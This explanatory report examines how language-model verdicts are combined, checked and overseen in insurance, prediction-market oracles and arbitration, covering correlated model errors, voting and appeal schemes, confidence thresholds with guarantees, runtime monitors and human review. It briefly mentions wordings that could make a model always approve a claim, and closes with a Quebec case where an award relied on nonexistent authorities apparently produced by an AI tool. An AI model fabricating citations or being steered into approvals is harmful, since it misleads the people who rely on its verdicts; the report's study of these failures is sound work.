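Many of these panels mixed strong and weak models, so the weaker models could outvote the stronger ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that three different models with similar accuracy beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points in one test. Diversity therefore helps when it doesn't require less accurate models. Chen also tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them. Voting can't correct those errors because it can only select an answer that at least one model gave.

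### Whether opposite biases cancel

Mixing models can also offset their biases, but only if they err in opposite directions, as when one leans towards "yes" and another towards "no". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Some correlation is unavoidable because unexpected events surprise every forecaster, but the figure for human forecasters is typically only 0.1 to 0.3. The study covered forecasts, not verdicts, but Kohli's panel showed a common lean in verdicts too. In about half of the mistakes that all nine judges shared, they reported a contradiction where there was none.

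Choosing models from different companies reduces the problem only slightly. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that explains why. If two models accept invalid cases at rates *a* and *b*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of invalid cases that both accept is:

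*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Suppose the insurer pays a claim only if two models both approve it, and each approves 20 per cent of invalid claims. If their errors were independent, both would approve 4 per cent of invalid claims. With an error correlation of 0.36, both would approve 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families when they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The measured rates of shared false acceptances barely differed, at 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent for mixed pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

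Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no reference verdicts. The caller asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For example, it could ask whether the organiser cancelled before the city's order, then whether the organiser cancelled after it. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, whatever the truth is. The check misses errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

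### How many votes to require

Instead of following the majority, the caller can pay only if every model approves, or pay if at least one does. As an example, suppose three models each have the error rates from the insurer's earlier example, 20 per cent for false acceptances and 2 per cent for false rejections, and that their errors are independent, an assumption we make only for the moment.

| Approvals needed to pay | False acceptance | False rejection |
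|---|---|---|
| One of three | 48.8% | less than 0.01% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.8% | 5.9% |

Requiring every model to approve a claim protects the insurer from paying false claims, but it also rejects more valid claims from organisers. Correlated errors weaken that protection, because when one model accepts a false claim, the others often do too.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested voting rules with 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Setting the number of required votes according to how serious each type of error is, instead of always using a majority, cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for correlated errors cut it further, to 50.77, so most of the benefit came from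 deciding which error is worse. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority had almost no benefit.

### GenLayer's panels and appeals

GenLayer combines voting with appeals. Suppose one AI agent hires another to translate a manual, then refuses to release the payment from escrow, claiming that the last chapter is missing. GenLayer's documentation, as of June 2026, describes the following steps for such a dispute.

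1. The network assigns a group of validators, computers that each run a language model, and makes one the leader. GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, an older page, gives the usual number as five, chosen at random.
2. The leader runs the contract, with any web searches and model queries it calls for, and proposes a result, such as "pay the translator".
3. The other validators run the contract themselves and submit encrypted votes, so nobody can copy a colleague's vote.
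4. The leader reveals its data and the validators reveal their votes.
5. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result and opens a window for appeals. Otherwise a new leader may take over, or the case may end as "undetermined".
6. If nobody appeals in time, the result becomes final and irreversible.

The contract's developer also chooses what counts as agreement. For a choice between "pay" and "refuse", the developer can require the answers to match. For longer answers, another model can judge whether two are equivalent, but its judgment could also be wrong.

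In the older page's version of step 3, the validators evaluate the leader's output without first reaching their own answer. This may make them less independent, because they can adopt the leader's mistakes.

Anyone can appeal during the window by posting a bond, a deposit they may lose if the appeal fails. A founding member told DL News that the window lasts 30 minutes. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators join the original group and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader runs it again and the combined group reviews the result. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator on the network has taken part. Doubling five and keeping the number odd gives panels of 11, then 23. A successful appellant receives a reward.

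GenLayer's overview instead describes the appeal panel as a "fresh" set of validators. An appeal is harder to win if the original five stay on a panel of 11 and stick to their verdict, because all six newcomers then have to vote the other way to overturn it.

If validators were right 82 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority of five would be right 95.6 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 would be right 99.3 per cent of the time, and 23 would bring this to 99.98. Li and Hai give a formula for the error that remains in an infinitely large panel with correlated errors:

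error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *p* is each judge's accuracy and *ρ* is the correlation between the judges' underlying tendencies to err. This correlation is higher than the kind Kota used, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Li and Hai measured an average *ρ* of about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. With *p* at 0.82, the remaining error is Φ(−0.915 / 0.775), or about 12 per cent. On these assumptions, the panel would be right at most about 88 per cent of the time, however many appeals were allowed.

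An appeal can therefore correct an unlucky draw of validators, but it helps much less when most models make the same mistake. If the missing chapter was in a file that the contract never fetched, 23 validators would miss it as easily as five. The appellant would need to get that file into the evidence.

### UMA's optimistic oracle

UMA, which settles Polymarket's bets, resolves most questions without a vote. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome stands unless somebody else puts up money to challenge it within a fixed period, the *challenge window*. Kota says this window lasts between two hours and two days. The design is called an optimistic oracle because it assumes that proposals are right. A model can make the proposals, as UMA's experimental bot did, while people with money at stake look for its errors.

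If someone challenges a proposed answer, the question can go to UMA token holders. They vote in secret and then reveal their votes, which takes two to four days. Voters whom the system counts as wrong lose part of their stake. On Polymarket, a first challenge often leads to a new proposal, and token holders vote only if someone challenges that too.

According to Kota, challengers dispute only about 1.5 per cent of proposals. This figure doesn't show how many proposals are wrong. It could be that 1.5 per cent are wrong and challengers catch them all, or that 5 per cent are wrong and challengers catch fewer than a third. Some disputes are also about timing, and in those cases the proposed outcome may later turn out to be right.

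### When silence is evidence

The reliability of an unchallenged verdict depends on how many wrong verdicts people challenge. Suppose 5 per cent of proposed verdicts are wrong and nobody challenges a correct one. If challengers catch 90 per cent of the wrong ones, only about 0.5 per cent of unchallenged verdicts are wrong. If they catch 20 per cent, about 4 per cent are wrong, which is hardly better than the 5 per cent expected without a challenge window.

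For someone to challenge a wrong verdict, they have to lose by it, hear of it in time, have access to the evidence and be able to afford the bond. They also have to expect to gain from challenging. Let *q* be the chance that the final vote goes their way, *S* the money they recover if it does, *R* any reward, *B* the bond and *c* the cost of checking the facts. A challenge pays if:

*q*(*S* + *R*) > (1 − *q*)*B* + *c*

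Suppose the bond is $500, the reward is $250 and checking costs $20. A bettor with $10,000 at stake should challenge even if the chance of winning is only 5 per cent. A bettor with $100 at stake needs at least a 62 per cent chance of winning, so may not challenge a wrong verdict.

Polymarket's disputes fit this reasoning. The disputed markets that Wen and colleagues collected had a total trading volume of $972 million, or about $1.7 million each, while the average settled market had about $125,000 by ACDC's count. Large markets may simply attract harder questions, but errors in small ones probably also go unchallenged because correcting them isn't worth the trouble.

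A challenge window would work badly for claims that the insurer's model wrongly accepts. The organiser who gets the money won't complain, and no one else outside the insurer is harmed by the payment or sees the file. Only the insurer could challenge the payment, and it would have to check the claim first, which is the work it bought the model to avoid. An organiser whose claim was wrongly refused might not read the letter within 30 minutes, whereas an AI agent in an escrow dispute could watch for verdicts all day.

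Whether anyone disputes a proposed outcome also depends on whether bettors trust the final vote. UMA weights votes by stake, so someone with more than half of the votes cast can decide the result alone. If that person has also bet on the market, they can vote for their own profit. Other bettors who expect this won't pay to challenge even a plainly wrong outcome, because they see little chance of winning. The market then settles without a dispute, which makes it look as though everyone agreed.

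UMA's defence is that buying enough tokens to control the vote should cost more than anyone could gain from it. That doesn't stop a holder who already owns the tokens, and low turnout makes control cheaper. If only 20 per cent of tokens are voted, just over 10 per cent of all tokens is enough to win. The penalty for voting wrongly can make this worse, because when the majority defines which votes are wrong, a small holder is safer copying the expected winner than voting for what they believe.

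Wen and colleagues warn of concentrated voting but don't measure it. After the Zelensky suit market, traders complained of centralised control, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation. A rule barring anyone with a bet from voting would remove the conflict of interest, but it would be hard to enforce because one person can hold tokens in one anonymous account and bets in another.

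## When to act on a verdict, check it first or pass the case on

A caller that receives a verdict can act on it, pay for a check first or pass the case to someone else. The cheapest choice depends on the chance *p* that the verdict is wrong, the loss *L* from a wrong decision and the cost *c* of a review. Acting at once loses *pL* on average. A reviewer who never errs prevents that loss, so the review pays when:

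*pL* > *c*

Real reviewers do err. If the decision is still wrong with probability *r* after the review, the caller pays *c* and also loses *rL* on average. The review then pays when:

(*p* − *r*)*L* > *c*

A human or automated reviewer that is no more accurate than the model is therefore never worth paying for, however much is at stake. When GPT-4 checked its own Blocksworld plans, it cut the share of wrong outcomes only from 45 to 39 per cent, so each check was worth 6 per cent of the loss from a wrong outcome.

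### Kota's routing result

To use the rule, a deployer needs an estimate of *p* for each kind of case. Kota's thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, estimates *p* by grouping its 1,189 questions according to whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91.

| The three models' answers | Questions | Majority right |
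|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% |

Confidence is informative when the models agree but nearly useless otherwise. The thesis suggests automatically settling only the questions on which the models are unanimous and highly confident, 47 per cent of the total, and sending the rest to people.

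The confidence-weighted vote was right on 992 questions, or 83.43 per cent of the total. The confident group contained 551 of these, which leaves 441 right answers among the other 626 questions, an accuracy of about 70 per cent. So *p* is about 0.021 for the confident group and 0.296 for the others.

Suppose a perfect review costs $15. If a wrong settlement costs $100, acting on a confident verdict loses $2.13 on average, so the caller should automate it. Acting on one of the others loses about $30, so the caller should have it reviewed. If a wrong settlement costs $1,000, the average loss on a confident verdict is $21.30, and even those are worth reviewing. The totals for all 1,189 questions are:

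| Policy | Errors cost $100 | Errors cost $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every verdict | $19,700 | $197,000 |
| Review the 626 less certain verdicts | $10,590 | $21,390 |
| Review every verdict | $17,835 | $17,835 |

Kota's split is the cheapest of these policies when an error costs between about $51 and $700. A small change in the reviewer's accuracy can change the upper limit a lot. If reviewers are wrong 1 per cent of the time, reviewing a confident verdict when an error would cost $1,000 saves $11.30 but costs $15.

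The 2.1 per cent error rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 errors. If the questions were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.7 per cent, which would put the upper limit between about $1,400 and $400. The real range is wider, because the 1,189 questions come from 703 markets and errors on related questions tend to occur together. Kota also set the confidence cut-off afterwards, using the same questions, though the cut-off is a median, which leaves little room for tuning.

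An average can also hide low accuracy on the cases a deployer is deciding about. Kota's thesis ranks questions from most to least certain. Accuracy is 97.5 per cent on the top half and 90.1 per cent on the top three-quarters, which implies only about 75 per cent on the third quarter. A deployer deciding whether to automate the questions in that third quarter should use the 75 per cent figure rather than the 90.1 per cent average.

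### Putting a price on an error

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose pricing errors, delays and unanswered questions in dollars, so that a deployer can compare systems by a single number. They price a wrong medical diagnosis at $333, based on an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and their estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit.

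That is roughly what the error costs the hospital, but it leaves out the harm to misdiagnosed patients who don't sue. Similarly, if the insurer's model wrongly refuses a €20,000 claim and the organiser gives up, the insurer is €20,000 better off, so a calculation that includes only its own losses will never justify reviewing refusals. A deployer should therefore use separate values of *L* for false acceptances and false rejections, and include what the affected person loses.

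Delay belongs in *c*. A review that costs $15 in wages may also hold up a payment for days, as UMA's vote does.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Acting only on verdicts above some level of confidence is known as *selective prediction*. The obvious way to set the threshold is to choose the lowest level at which few enough verdicts were wrong in past cases with known answers, but a lucky sample can make that threshold too low. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this method in *Trust or Escalate*, using GPT-4 to compare summaries and aiming for 90 per cent agreement with people. The method reached the target in only 47.5 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data.

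Their own method adds a margin for luck. The deployer chooses α, the highest acceptable error rate among the verdicts it acts on, and δ, the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold that breaks this limit. It then takes these steps:

1. Collect a few hundred past cases with reference verdicts, called the calibration set, and record the model's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very strict threshold λ.
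3. Count the verdicts with confidence of at least λ, and the errors among them. Compute an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors with probability δ.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower λ slightly and repeat step 3. At the first failure, return to the last threshold that passed.
5. Act on new verdicts with confidence of at least λ and pass on the rest.

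The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set:

P(verdict matches the reference | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

As an invented example, suppose the insurer has 500 past claims and sets α at 5 per cent and δ at 10 per cent.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% | Pass |
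| 0.95 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 4.2% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 330 | 13 | 3.9% | 5.7% | Fail |

At a threshold of 0.90, the observed rate is within the limit, but a true rate of 5.7 per cent could have produced it by chance. The insurer therefore keeps the threshold at 0.95 and sends half of its claims to a handler. On the summaries, Jung and colleagues met their 90 per cent target in 90.8 per cent of splits, in line with the 10 per cent failure rate their δ allows, but the system gave no verdict on 44 per cent of the comparisons.

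A later method passes on fewer cases but gives a weaker guarantee. It belongs to *conformal risk control*, a family of methods that use a calibration set to keep an error rate below a chosen limit. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) accepts a threshold if the number of errors plus one is at most α times the number of accepted verdicts. In the insurer's example, 13 + 1 is less than 0.05 × 330 = 16.5, so a threshold of 0.90 would pass. However, the error rate stays within α only on average over many possible calibration sets, so an insurer that calibrates once could end up with a higher rate. In tests with a 10 per cent limit, average error rates were between 9.7 and 9.9 per cent, which leaves almost no margin. The older method is better for a deployer with one calibration set and a strict limit.

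Other successors evaluate uncertain cases further before giving them up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a second mode of evaluation for these cases and keeps the guarantee. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reduces the options to a shortlist that contains the right one with high probability, then chooses from it only if a further test supports the choice. In a market with twenty possible outcomes, a human reviewer could start from that shortlist.

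These guarantees cover the accepted verdicts as a whole. An overall error rate of 4 per cent could combine a rate of 1 per cent for concerts with 30 per cent for village fairs. The limit also applies only to how often errors occur, so a wrong €20,000 payment counts the same as a wrong €200 one.

### How much a system has to pass on

If a model is wrong more often than the deployer's limit allows, no choice of threshold can avoid passing cases on. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. Let μ be the model's error rate on all cases. The best possible system would pass on only wrong verdicts. If it passes on a share *s* of all cases, the error rate among the rest is (μ − *s*)/(1 − *s*). Setting this equal to α and solving gives:

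*s* = (μ − α)/(1 − α)

Kota's weighted vote had an error rate of 16.6 per cent overall and 2.1 per cent in the confident group. A perfect confidence signal would have reached 2.1 per cent by sending about 15 per cent of the questions to people, but Kota's signal required sending 53 per cent. The models had answered most of those questions correctly. A better confidence signal could reduce the number sent, but going below about 15 per cent at the same error rate would require a more accurate model.

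### When new cases differ from old ones

The guarantees assume that calibration cases and new cases are *exchangeable*, as if all were drawn from one pool in no particular order. Suppose the insurer's confident verdicts are wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary claims and 30 per cent of claims with conflicting dates. If 5 per cent of confident verdicts involve conflicting dates, the overall error rate is about 2.5 per cent. If a stormy month raises that share to 20 per cent, the error rate rises to 6.8 per cent, even though the model and the threshold are the same. A new type of policy or an updated model could also invalidate the guarantee.

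Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and judging answers from others. The target still held in more than 90 per cent of runs. Kotte tested larger changes, such as calibrating on one collection of trivia questions and then using another. The error rate exceeded the 10 per cent limit in 14 of 16 transfers. These tests were severe because the models were wrong on at least 40 per cent of the new cases. Even with a perfect signal, a system would have had to pass at least a third of those cases on to stay within the limit.

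Adjusting the threshold as results come in helps with gradual change. In one of Kotte's tests, it cut the share of set-ups that broke the limit from 60 to 4 per cent. It did not bring the 14 failed transfers within the limit, and Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change if it receives outcomes only for the verdicts that were acted on. A monitor that received the right answer to every case stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers.

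The insurer has the opposite gap in its information. It learns the right answers to the claims it passes on, because handlers decide them, but it learns little about claims it wrongly paid. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, fill this gap with random audits. Their method scores each case between 0 and 1 using a check that needs few resources. It accepts cases above an upper threshold, rejects cases below a lower one and sends those in between to a strong check. It also sends a small random share of the cases outside that range to the strong check.

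The thresholds then move with the results of the strong check. When it finds an invalid case, the upper threshold rises if the case scored above it and falls slightly if the case scored below. The step sizes make the threshold settle where a share α of invalid cases scores above it. An audited case gets more weight because it represents similar cases that nobody checked. The lower threshold works the same way for valid cases, so the deployer can set separate limits on false acceptances and false rejections.

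On small Sudoku puzzles, this method solved 43.1 per cent with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, while checking every move solved 44.2 per cent with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The guarantee needs no assumption about which cases arrive, but it treats the strong check as always right and includes an allowance for chance that is large at low volumes. With 1,000 invalid claims and audits of 5 per cent, the allowance at 95 per cent confidence is more than 40 percentage points, which makes the guarantee almost useless. With 100,000 invalid claims, it is about 4 points. An insurer with 500 invalid claims a year can still use the method but would have to rely on its own measurements instead of the theorem.

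### From cheap models to strong ones to people

In a *cascade*, a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger model, which may pass some to a person. Jung and colleagues extend their method to cascades by calibrating a threshold for each model. On the summaries, two cheap models made 56 per cent of the decisions and GPT-4 made the rest.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, choose the thresholds by minimising one quantity:

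risk = P(wrong and not passed to a person) + λ*c* × computing cost + λ*a* × P(passed to a person)

This is the cost rule applied to the whole system and divided by *L*. The weight λ*a* is the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error, so a $15 review and a $1,000 loss give a weight of 0.015. They also point out that a large model can check a small model's answer for much less than it costs to write its own, because reading text costs less than writing it.

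The saving from trying a cheap model first is often too small to matter. On hard mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that sending everything straight to the large model usually beat a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10, assuming delay cost nothing. When delay cost $30 an hour, the threshold rose to $10. For a €20,000 claim, saving a few cents on computing is irrelevant, so a cascade is useful mainly for limiting how many cases reach people.

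One cascade, which used Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, was an exception and beat the large model alone at error prices up to $10,000. This Llama model was less accurate than a smaller one in the same test, but it was unusually good at detecting its own mistakes, which matters more for a first model than accuracy does. It also graded all the answers in the study, with access to the correct ones, and Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge that this may have biased the results in its favour.

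Because models make many of the same errors, passing a hard case to a stronger model may not help. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) let early models abstain without passing the case to later ones. Across six benchmarks, this cut costs by 13.0 per cent and errors by 5.0 per cent, while abstentions rose by 4.1 per cent.

### Six ways to rely less on a model

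A deployer can adjust more than the thresholds that determine whether a case gets checked. Samani and Atkeson list six ways a system can change how much it relies on a model as evidence about the model's errors accumulates. Each requires the system to have something else to fall back on.

| Way | What the deployer adjusts | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Who or what decides | A data feed settles football bets and the model settles political ones | Another decider |
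| Influence | How much the model's answer counts | A judge model with more past errors gets a smaller share of the vote | Other answers to combine with it |
| Invocation | When to ask the model | A test suite queries the model only if ordinary assertions leave a result open | A way to continue without asking |
| Oversight | Whether to check before acting | A handler reads every claim above €5,000 | A way to check |
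| Persistence | Whether an earlier verdict stays in force | A supplier's approval for monthly payments lapses after a complaint | A way to stop or replace it |
| Latitude | Which answers the model may give | The model may choose "pay" or "escalate" but never "refuse" | Code that enforces the list |

Limiting which verdicts the model can give is useful when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. If wrongful refusals do the most harm, the insurer can let the model approve easy claims but not refuse any. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the model refused only 590, so handlers could decide all of those and leave the other 94 per cent to the model. But they would not see the 100 invalid claims that it approved.

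The evidence that such adjustments help comes mostly from robots, experiments and puzzles. In the comparisons that Samani and Atkeson review, adjusting reliance does better than fixing it in advance, but they describe this research as emerging and limited.

### Errors too costly to leave to averages

Suppose that once in 10,000 claims the model misreads an amount and the program pays €2 million instead of €20,000. The average loss is €198 per claim, enough to justify a €50 review of every claim. But a routine audit would probably miss such a rare error, so the insurer wouldn't know that the reviews were justified. If the model is confident when it misreads amounts, a confidence threshold won't catch the error either.

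A line of ordinary code can prevent it by blocking any transfer larger than the insured sum in the policy database. This works however often the model errs, so nobody has to estimate the error rate. Samani and Atkeson describe three such mechanisms, all of which must work independently of the model:

- A *validator* checks an answer before use, as VAL did with the Blocksworld plans. An insurer's validator could compare the time of the city's order with the time of the organiser's announcement.
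- A *filter* changes the action instead of rejecting it, for example by reducing a payment to the insured sum.
- A *monitor* watches the system as it runs and switches to a fallback. It could freeze payments once the day's total passes €100,000, which would limit the damage if somebody found a wording that always made the model approve.

These mechanisms can enforce only written rules. In the concert case, a false acceptance sends €20,000 to the right account under a valid policy, so it passes every size limit. Comparing the two times would catch the error only if both are correct, and a validator can't detect whether the organiser has altered the date on an announcement. The written rule may also differ from what people meant, as in some of the audits that Bartoletti and colleagues examined. A monitor must also act before the smart contract sends the money, because freezing further payments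 doesn't recover what has already been sent.

Payment limits do not help an organiser whose valid claim the model refuses. They can also cause false rejections if the database holds an outdated insured sum. A blocked payment should therefore go to a person instead of counting as a refusal.

When no rule can identify the severe error, the system can only limit how often it happens. Samani and Atkeson give the example of KnowNo, a robot planner that scores the possible next actions and keeps those above a calibrated threshold. If only one action remains, the robot performs it. Otherwise, it asks the user. An insurer could do the same with "pay" and "refuse", but automation quickly becomes harder to justify as the sums grow. If a €20,000 claim can be reviewed without error for €50, acting unchecked is cheaper only if the model is wrong less than 0.25 per cent of the time. To show that with 95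 per cent confidence, the insurer would need to audit about 1,200 verdicts on such claims and find no errors.

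## What review by a person adds

Deployers often respond to worries about a model's errors by promising that a person will stay involved. How much this helps depends on which cases reach the person and what information comes with them. At the concert insurer, a claims handler might have any of four jobs.

| The person's job | At the insurer | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Decide with a model's draft | The handler reads the file and writes the decision, starting from the model's draft | Mistakes in the draft that the handler adopts |
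| Approve every verdict | The handler confirms or changes each verdict before it takes effect | Mistakes that aren't visible in the material on the handler's screen |
| Decide escalated cases | The handler gets only the claims on which the model is unsure | Mistakes the model makes with confidence |
| Hear appeals | The handler gets only the claims whose organisers object | Wrongful payments, and wrongful refusals that nobody contests |

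The last two jobs take less work because most verdicts take effect without anyone looking at them. In Kota's test on prediction markets, people who handled only the escalated questions would not have seen the 12 errors among the confident verdicts. A person in either of the first two jobs could catch any error, but would have to do more than read the model's reasons and agree with them.

### How reviewers can make verdicts worse

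In an invented example, a model gives 10,000 verdicts and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewers check every verdict, catching 40 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturning 3 per cent of the right ones.

| Model's verdict | Number | Overturned by reviewers | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Right | 9,500 | 285 | 285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 485 | 585 |

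After the review, 5.85 per cent of the verdicts are wrong. Reviewers who approved everything unread would have left the figure at 5 per cent. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*pk* > (1 − *p*)*v*

Here *p* is the model's error rate, *k* is the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers catch and *v* is the share of right verdicts that they overturn. If *p* is 5 per cent and *k* is 40 per cent, review reduces errors only if *v* is below 2.1 per cent. Reviewers with the same *k* and a *v* of 3 per cent would add errors to this model's verdicts, but they would cut a 10 per cent error rate to 8.7 per cent. They help only when the model's error rate is above about 7 per cent, so a deployer that upgrades to a better model may find that a review process which used to reduce errors now adds them.

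This calculation counts all errors equally. If the 200 errors that reviewers caught were €20,000 payments and the 285 they introduced were €1,000 ones, the review would still save the insurer a lot of money.

Skilled people can be wrong often enough that their review could make results worse. If the federal judges in Posner and Saran's car-accident case had replaced GPT-5's answers with their own, the results would have matched the designers' answer key much less often. But the judges decided without seeing a model's answer, so the experiment can't show how many would have deferred to it.

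*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself. To measure it, an experimenter can give reviewers cases with known answers and attach wrong recommendations to some of them. A second group decides the same cases without recommendations. If 80 per cent of the second group get a case right but only 50 per cent of the first group do, the wrong recommendation has lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. The experimenter can also attach correct recommendations to other cases to measure how often reviewers overturn them.

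An agreement rate can't replace such a test. The 91 per cent agreement in Utah's prescription pilot doesn't show how many of the rejected recommendations were wrong, or how many bad renewals the physicians approved. In the invented example, reviewers agree with the model 95 per cent of the time, but 59 per cent of their corrections are mistakes.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

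The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, opened its AI Arbitrator to construction disputes on 3 November 2025. The system accepts only cases with two parties and no live witnesses. The association says in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that it trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that the underlying models come from OpenAI.

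The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and Feiner's account of the arbitrator's screens together give these steps:

1. The claimant files the case and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it declines, an existing agreement to use the AAA sends the case to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
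3. The model summarises the submissions, builds a timeline and lists the main issues, such as whether there was a valid contract. The parties correct or comment on its summaries.
4. A human arbitrator, whom the AI system selects from the association's roster, receives the summaries with the parties' comments and confirms or edits each issue.
5. The model analyses the issues one by one, and the arbitrator can respond to each analysis.
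6. The model drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can "approve, edit, or rewrite any part of the draft award", then signs it.

The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Afterwards the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

The parties' corrections in step 3 are a useful check, because each side knows its own case and will notice if the model leaves out an invoice. But the parties see neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. If the model summarises a contract correctly and then misapplies it, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake.

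The arbitrator's job is somewhere between the first two in the table. The association maintains that the human arbitrator always decides, yet its rules have the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The rules require the arbitrator to work diligently and in good faith, but don't expressly require reading the original exhibits. Feiner describes packaged summaries as the arbitrator's starting point, whereas a person working without the system might begin with hundreds of pages. This difference presumably accounts for much of both the expected saving and the risk.

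The American Arbitration Association says its system resolves cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed similar figures to "early testing". As of March 2026 the system hadn't issued an award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The claimed savings therefore didn't come from completed cases, and nobody could yet calculate from real awards how often arbitrators revise the drafts.

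The association's estimate of case time is also hard to reconcile with its rules. It told Bloomberg Government (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026) that case time could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45. But its rules allow ten business days for the initial response and ten for each of three rounds of submissions. If parties used all of that time, eight weeks would pass before the model could draft anything. The shorter case time is possible only if parties file early or the association starts counting later.

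Feiner also reports the association's view that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI as with another human. That may be reassuring about consistency, but it doesn't establish an error rate, because two human arbitrators can disagree often or agree on a wrong answer.

### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

On 22 April 2026 a Canadian judge annulled an arbitral award because, in the judge's view, the arbitrator had handed his job to an AI tool. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award written by AI before this one. The facts below come from the Quebec Superior Court's judgment, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026).

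Centre de Santé Osman provides housing for adults who need care. It claimed about $1,225,000 from a public health authority, now part of Santé Québec, for places it had made available since August 2019. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. Under a national agreement, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, then had 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one on 1 August 2024, almost three years after the refusal. The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten names, as the procedure required. On 8 August 2025, after a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because it was late.

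The legal question was whether a contract can impose such a short deadline when Québec law normally gives three years to sue and forbids contracts to change that period. The arbitrator decided that it can, and cited five authorities in support:

- An article on limitation periods, attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, that nobody could find.
- Two decisions of Québec's Court of Appeal and one of its Superior Court. None of them exists, and each reference number leads to an unrelated case.
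- An arbitral award involving the hospital CHU Ste-Justine, which was supposed to have upheld a 30-day contractual limit. SOQUIJ, Québec's legal information service, confirmed that there is no such award. A real decision with a similar number concerns a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, not in a contract.

The arbitrator relied only on these authorities in his own reasoning. The other authorities in the award appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

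Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the deadline violated public order. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed because Québec courts can't reopen the merits of an award, and even a mistake about a mandatory law isn't a ground for annulment. He added that the Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable clause, which gave a building contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim.

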